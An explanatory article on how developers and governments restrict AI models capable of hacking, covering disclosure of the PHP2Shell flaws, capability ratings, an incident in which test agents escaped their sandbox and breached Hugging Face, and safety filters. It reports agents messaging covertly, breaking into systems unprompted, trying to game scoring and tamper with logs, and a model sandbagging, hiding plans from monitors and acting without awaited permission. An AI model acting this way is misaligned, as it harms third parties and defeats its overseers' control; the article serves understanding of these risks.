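# Access controls for AI models with hacking ability, and the government security systems built around them

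## What AI models can do in hacking and defence, and why access to them is restricted

Access controls for AI models with hacking ability are the technical measures, company policies and government rules that developers and states use to control who may use an AI model to find and attack flaws in software. The need for them grew sharply in 2026, when frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, began to find unknown flaws in widely used programs and write working attacks on them with little human help. This ability is dual-use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers, because a company repairing its software and a criminal trying to break into it both have to find the flaw first. Developers and governments therefore try to give defenders the ability early and keep it from attackers for as long as they can.

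### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another user's files or take over a server. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit developed for them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, found the flaw. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 internally to mean "no slice here". A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, so FFmpeg treats empty space as part of the picture, writes data outside the proper area of memory and crashes. An attacker could cause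 the crash with a specially built video. The researchers thought it would be hard to do anything worse with the flaw and did not count it as critical.

PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in the web programming language PHP, went much further. About 70% of websites run on PHP. The pair's history is unusually well documented, and it roughly follows the phases of discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment set out in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that helps researchers and software makers handle such cases.

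One of the two flaws came up in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in several years. PHP caps the memory that a single web request may use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that hit the cap at the wrong moment could make PHP leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupts memory. Nobody then knew how to use that corruption to achieve remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on somebody else's machine over a network. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) relays the foundation's explanation that every possible fix had drawbacks. A fix might break older programs, open new ways to crash servers, or force changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and feared releasing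 the wrong fix, and the work stalled and restarted over months.

In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to turn bugs that had seemed unexploitable into working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). Calif credited another researcher with the initial discovery and an exploit, and OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. At this point PHP2Shell was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed.

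Calif reported the flaws to PHP privately on 11 August, following a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers, who look after the program's code, and everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to write the fix in private and to draw up an embargo list of outsiders who learn of the flaw before the public does. The secrecy usually has a time limit, which Anthropic set at 90 days plus a further 45 for the flaws it found itself.

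A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Pearlman says this one changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The secret was kept for almost ten weeks. Then rumours spread on social media, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and the security firm Chainguard, which had received the patch early along with other distributors, released software containing it before the agreed time. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. It brought its own release forward by a day, to 21 October 2026.

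Even an orderly release helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attack attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the patch. The early attempts may not have succeeded, since the foundation examined several supposed exploits circulating on the eve of the release and found none that worked. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that statement, since the earliest recorded attempts came two months after Calif's report, but a careful attacker might have left no record.

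The remaining step, deployment, depended on thousands of separate administrators to install the patch on every affected machine. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive patches. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. By the end of October, the mass hacking that many feared had not happened, and Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted it. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

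### Where a model helps each side

Attackers' and defenders' work is most alike when they are looking for vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code on an isolated system and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the likeliest. Each copy read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to test it, and returned either nothing or a report with a demonstration of the attack. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger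 crash machines over the network. The procedure is the same whether the person who starts it intends to attack or defend. With open-source software, both sides also start with the same code, since anyone may read it.

Writing exploits helps attackers more directly than finding flaws does. The gap between finding a bug and building a working attack has always slowed attackers down, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* points out, and that gap has narrowed. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times, although the test setup left out some of the browser's outer defences. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit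 in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's exploit writing worried them more than its ability to find flaws, especially the way it could join partial exploits into a complete attack.

Defenders need exploits too, though. PHP's maintainers had known about one flaw for two years but made it their top priority only when reports with a working attack showed its full impact.

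After a flaw is reported and before it is patched, AI models help defenders more than attackers. They can check whether a report is correct, spot duplicates, write out the steps that reproduce the flaw and draft a repair. People still limit how quickly flaws are fixed. Anthropic had professional reviewers validate the most severe flaws it found before passing them on, to avoid flooding maintainers, and by 7 April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, so much of the unfinished work probably concerned serious flaws.

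Models still help attackers after a patch is released. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for known flaws when given only the flaw's public catalogue number and a pointer to the code change that fixed it. One of them, which gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks, and administrators could count on that delay when they scheduled updates. Models can also carry out the break-in itself. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents to do most of the tactical work against roughly 30 targets.

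It is not yet known whether AI models will help attackers or defenders more overall. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, and they compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input and watch for crashes. Fuzzers also raised fears of helping attackers, but they are now a routine part of defence. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds crashes, and a human expert still has to write the exploit. The researchers also say that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. This is the case for giving defenders a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers obtain a similar one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* tries to create a head start by giving selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview.

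### One request, two purposes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a developer who will patch the flaws or from someone looking for a way into a system. The model receives the same words and code in both cases. The word "my" doesn't prove ownership, because anyone can copy open-source code and call it their own. Asking for repairs instead of flaws changes little, since a repair shows where the flaw is.

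This ambiguity was central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said that defenders use the same capability every day. This is Anthropic's own description, and the company said the government's letter gave no specifics.

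A developer that blocks all such requests also blocks the people who repair software. OpenAI acknowledged in February that such restrictions had caused friction for good-faith work. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards on its next model would at first get in the way more than the company ultimately intended. Whether a request should be allowed depends on facts such as who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system, and these are mostly not in the text of the request.

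### Three places to control access

A developer can control access at the model's parameters, at the service through which people use it, and at the individual answer.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and they contain what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Controlling access to the parameters means deciding whether to publish them and, if not, guarding them against theft. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation of its internal systems and encrypted checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model.

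Most users have no access to the parameters. They send requests through an app or a programming interface to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The operator can ask for identification, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also place fewer restrictions on vetted users than on the public, which is called trusted access. With output-only access, people use the model through a product that returns a defined result, such as a patch, and cannot instruct the model directly. An operator can also shut down the whole service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disabled the two models for all customers within about a day of the June order.

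Developers can also control individual answers within a session that the service has already allowed. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. These filters let a company offer a model to the public while withholding part of what it can do. Jailbreaks can get past them, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every one. Companies also combine these controls with information about the user. OpenAI, for instance, makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers higher-risk.

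An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, outside the developer's control. Its users need no account, so the developer cannot vet them or suspend their access. Classifiers are separate programs that run around a model, so people who run the model themselves can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the parameters, but users can weaken or remove them with further training. The developer cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, so any decision to withhold it has to come before publication. Open weights also help defenders, who can use the model without a company's approval.

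Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on other models can achieve. Once a freely downloadable model can do the same work, an attacker refused by one company can switch to it. OpenAI wrote in February that many models with strong hacking ability, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

### Chronology

All dates are in 2026.

- 5 February: OpenAI announces Trusted Access for Cyber, its trusted-access programme.
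- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations.
- 2 June: The US president signs Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department issues an export-control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it ends on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.
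- 3 September: OpenAI begins the phased release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a "Critical" rating for hacking ability, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports.

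## How developers rate a model's hacking ability and protect it before release

Astra's "Critical" rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tests each new frontier model, compares the results with two levels, High and Critical, and chooses safeguards to match.

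### The High and Critical levels

A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale. It might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with a fair amount of protection), or by automating both the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model is rated Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI used the same wording when it released Astra in September 2026.

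Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards against misuse. It can argue that they are good enough because the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, because monitoring catches abusers before they do unacceptable damage, or because only trustworthy people get access. OpenAI must also guard the model with strict security controls during development. Before using the model widely inside the company, it needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend.

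For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans a release. The 2025 text does not list these safeguards, but it requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified what would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, with Astra possibly at the threshold, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its work, described new safeguards in a series of posts, and then judged them sufficient. That is a defensible reading of the halt clause, but within a few weeks the company both wrote the standard and decided that it had met it.

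OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold, and can add longer studies by experts. These scores don't settle the rating automatically. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

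Other developers' policies have a similar outline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, lists shared features that include commitments to test a model's full ability and conditions for halting development. In 2025, though, the policies treated hacking differently. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks, and a lower "alert threshold" to give warning before a model reached it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking, but the company committed to keep testing for the ability and to consider tiered access for models that had it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) also compares who reviews the risk. At Google DeepMind, internal safety councils approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its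 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

On 7 August 2026, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI made the announcement before any formal finding and tightened its internal controls immediately.

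OpenAI measures a model's ability with the usual safeguards reduced, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The table shows results for Astra and Sol. Its descriptions come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model. Several of the scores come from a summary, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
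| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | The same, with 20 flaws made public in June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in various programs into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 known flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
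| SRE-Bench, first attempt | Work out how programs function without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch, and it gets full credit if it manages to run code of its choice in any of five attempts. Many of the flaws are old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built the internal version from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's much lower score on that version suggests that familiarity with the older flaws had helped, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Astra still scored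 more than three times as high as Sol on the internal version, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

OpenAI's security experts then tested Astra on a widely used, hardened browser and the kernel, or core, of a widely used, hardened operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and some common research tools. They could then supervise it for safety and check its results, but not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox, the isolated area in which a browser handles web pages, and ran commands on the computer. On the operating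 system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 86 of 226 attack goals, against 34 for Sol. It succeeded on 63% of the easy goals, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none of the seven in the top "Elite" class. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra exploited a common browser, but with the sandbox switched off.

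OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The company's expert tests support the first condition for two hardened targets, but it is a matter of judgement whether those targets and the benchmark results amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's results make the designation look cautious, though the two groups may have given the model different amounts of time and computing power, and 41 hours with dozens of helpers is generous. There is less public evidence on the second condition, which concerns new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

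### What the tests show about defended networks

A defended network has people and tools that watch for intruders, settings that an attacker cannot see in advance, and staff who can stop an attack partway through. Most of Astra's tests had none of these. The model often had the source code, and it could fail repeatedly without setting off an alarm. Its high scores show that some of the hardest steps in an attack no longer need a human expert, but the tests did not measure how often a complete attack would succeed against an organisation that is watching for intruders.

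Irregular's multi-stage scenarios require the model to plan an attack, carry it out and recover from failures. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for Sol. In a separate set of short tasks, Astra scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, and Sol scored 51%. If models improve at breaking in faster than at hiding, defenders who monitor their networks may keep an advantage that software tests don't measure. The evidence for this is thin because the whole set had only 22 tasks, split between evasion and two other skills.

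Tests can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound because better tools or longer runs might raise them. A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing, although OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this unprompted in its hacking tests. The US government has its own classified benchmark from the National Security Agency, so it does not rely on developers' scores alone.

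Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploitation is easier to compare because researchers can give two models the same flaws and count the working attacks, as Anthropic did with Firefox. The number of new flaws found rises with the money spent on the search, so a fair comparison would need an older model to search the same code with the same budget.

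Epoch AI's finding affects the case for restricting such a model. If cheaper models find many of the same flaws, defenders without Mythos Preview lose less than the early publicity implied. Restricting it also denies attackers help with the step that has slowed them down most.

### Why protection starts before release

Someone who steals a model's parameters can use the model without any of the developer's other controls, so the developer needs to protect the parameters from the moment the model becomes dangerous, which may be months before release.

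OpenAI requires several layers of protection for High models, including physical security, separate networks, encryption, strong login checks and round-the-clock monitoring, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces others. The framework also covers insiders. Employees should have only the access their work requires, the company should log and review that access, and more than one person should approve changes to critical systems. OpenAI also tightened access to Astra's encrypted checkpoints. Encryption stops a thief from using a copied file, but OpenAI has to decrypt the model to run it, so it also has to control the computers that run the model and the people who can reach them.

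A model can threaten the company building it. Developers train and test models as agents, which work through long tasks by running programs and using other tools. The training and testing take place on the developer's own computers, often with weaker safeguards than the public version has. The 2025 framework warned that a High model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past both sandboxing and monitoring.

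### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using the test, ExploitGym, to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

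The agents worked in isolated sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software. They used it to leave messages for one another, then found a previously unknown flaw in it and got onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its live infrastructure, though nobody had told them to attack it. They used login details left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems to get in, then downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data.

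OpenAI's technical report dates the first messages between agents to May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 5 July other staff found that agents had taken control of the software service. They shut it down and fixed the flaw they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, the agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

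Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of messages at more than 70,000.

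OpenAI first described models that would go to extreme lengths to find the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test assigned scores. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. Because they kept going long after they had found a shortcut, the incident is harder to explain as just an excessive search for answers.

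OpenAI took the incident as proof that the abilities it had measured in laboratory tests carry over to real targets, because the agents broke into a working company's systems without seeing the source code. Hugging Face stopped the agents only after they had gained extensive access. Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

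### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also rebuilt its research networks so that agents could not reach the internet by breaking a single program or service, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

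OpenAI's monitoring changed most after the incident. Previously, it had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Now small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a case surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A response within about an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt July's intrusion, which took days, but may be too slow for a faster attack.

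OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra. From 7 August it monitored all use of the model with tools, including employees' everyday work, and paused any activity that did not meet the new security rules. Astra-based models also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and their use was then restricted for a period.

OpenAI offered evidence that Astra was less likely than Sol to repeat the incident. It placed both models in a simulation built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting but forbidden security systems within reach. OpenAI reported that Sol tried to get into them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test around a known failure, so it shows little about unfamiliar situations, and on 9 September the company added a note that an absence of observed failures does not prove reliability. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against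 Open Source Maintainers in Testing* highlighted less reassuring results in the same system card. In simulations run by outside evaluators, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software. It sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without an answer.

Monitoring also has a weakness, because it relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in it. When instructed to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes succeeded.

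By the autumn OpenAI was treating containment as a condition for training as well as for release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. On 18 November it published an outline of its safeguards from training to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitored every internal use of its models that involved tools, and the incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

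California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July will probably matter to that claim, because OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken over an internal service, and it resumed testing within two days. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion, but it had switched them off for the test.

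## How filters block dangerous requests in public models

Filters like those OpenAI had switched off for its July test also let a company sell a dangerous model to the public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released together on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that block hacking and some other risky work, and anyone can buy it. Mythos 5 has no such block on hacking, and at first only partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $50 per million written for both. *Claude Fable 5*, an early review by the security firm CovertSwarm, described the difference between them as one of permission rather than capability.

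Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April because it did not yet have filters it trusted. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the filters. It has kept separate public and restricted models for versions 5.1 (September) and 5.2 (November), and offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted organisations.

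### From request to answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage filter. As the model processes a conversation, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text. A small detector called a probe checks these activations in all traffic and flags suspicious conversations. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, takes more compute and examines only the small share of conversations that the probe flags. The filter uses both results to determine whether to block.

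Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, altered to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and on attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

The filter checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. It also checks what the model writes and can cut off an answer partway through. In the ExploitBench test, Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, though the test includes no attempts to evade the filter. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often worked on an attack for some time before it was blocked.

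According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a filter blocks a request in the company's apps, a notice appears and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The app labels the answer with that model's name and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. Users can switch back to Fable, but the old request is still in the conversation and may trigger the filter again. They can also turn off automatic transfers, and then a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose another model. Software companies that use Fable through the programming interface have to set up the transfer themselves.

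Anthropic originally planned to make Fable's answers to a narrow set of requests about building frontier models less effective without telling users. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, and those requests now lead to a visible transfer too.

An attacker whom the filter transfers from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 loses most of the help with writing exploits but much less of the help with reproducing known flaws. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts on flaws in Firefox, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, a test in which a model reproduces a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Opus 4.8 also has its own filters, which may further limit the help an attacker gets.

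Monitoring continues after the model has answered. Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that look harmless one at a time. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in November the company began a public test of a system for these customers, which looks for such patterns while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage.

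Anthropic also has Claude review its own conversations, a method described by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm it is and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These rates measure agreement with another AI system, which may miss some of the same cases. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

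### The safety margin

A filter has to draw a line somewhere between clearly safe and clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately draws it closer to the clearly safe ones, so the filter also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches.

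Because of the margin, the filter still blocks a dangerous request that looks somewhat safer to the classifier than it is. The margin also means that a user with a minor jailbreak can get help only with requests the filter was blocking out of caution, and would need a much stronger jailbreak to get a working attack.

Anthropic later published the four categories that its classifiers try to tell apart.

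| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, destroying data, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the margin |
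| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the prohibited activities also have defensive uses. Defenders, for instance, practise hiding from security software to test whether it works. The company prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders. It blocks high-risk dual use, by contrast, because it cannot yet reliably tell who is asking and with what permission.

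### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The filter blocks 99 malicious requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so about 0.2% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

In general, if *p* is the malicious share of all requests, *r* the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the malicious share of blocked requests is

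*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the harmless requests in the second term far outnumber the malicious ones, however good *r* is. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. The next table adds two more invented filters, one with a narrower margin and one with a wider one.

| Illustrative filter | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious share of blocks |
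|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower margin: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Original: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Wider margin: catches all 100, wrongly blocks 10% | 100 | 0 | 99,990 | 0.1% |

Going from the narrower margin to the original stops four more malicious requests, but blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones for each. Stopping the last malicious request blocks another 50,000 harmless ones. Whether these extra blocks are justified depends on how much damage a single missed request could do and what a wrongly blocked user loses. Transferring the request to a weaker model reduces the user's loss, because they get a worse answer instead of none, and this makes a wide margin easier to defend.

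The calculation leaves out repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a long attack is harder to complete because many requests must get past the filter. But if blocked requests never lead to an account being closed, attackers can keep practising indefinitely, so the later monitoring matters even when the filter works well.

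### The classifier added in June 2026

Outside testers tried to break Fable 5's filters before launch. A public contest that rewarded successful attacks ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic aims to make such jailbreaks so slow and costly that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

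Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report prompted the US government's export-control order of 12 June. Anthropic then tested other models. Weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only into the safety margin.

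Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's involvement, and Fable 5 returned with it on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but that figure is little evidence of how well it blocks methods nobody has reported yet. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

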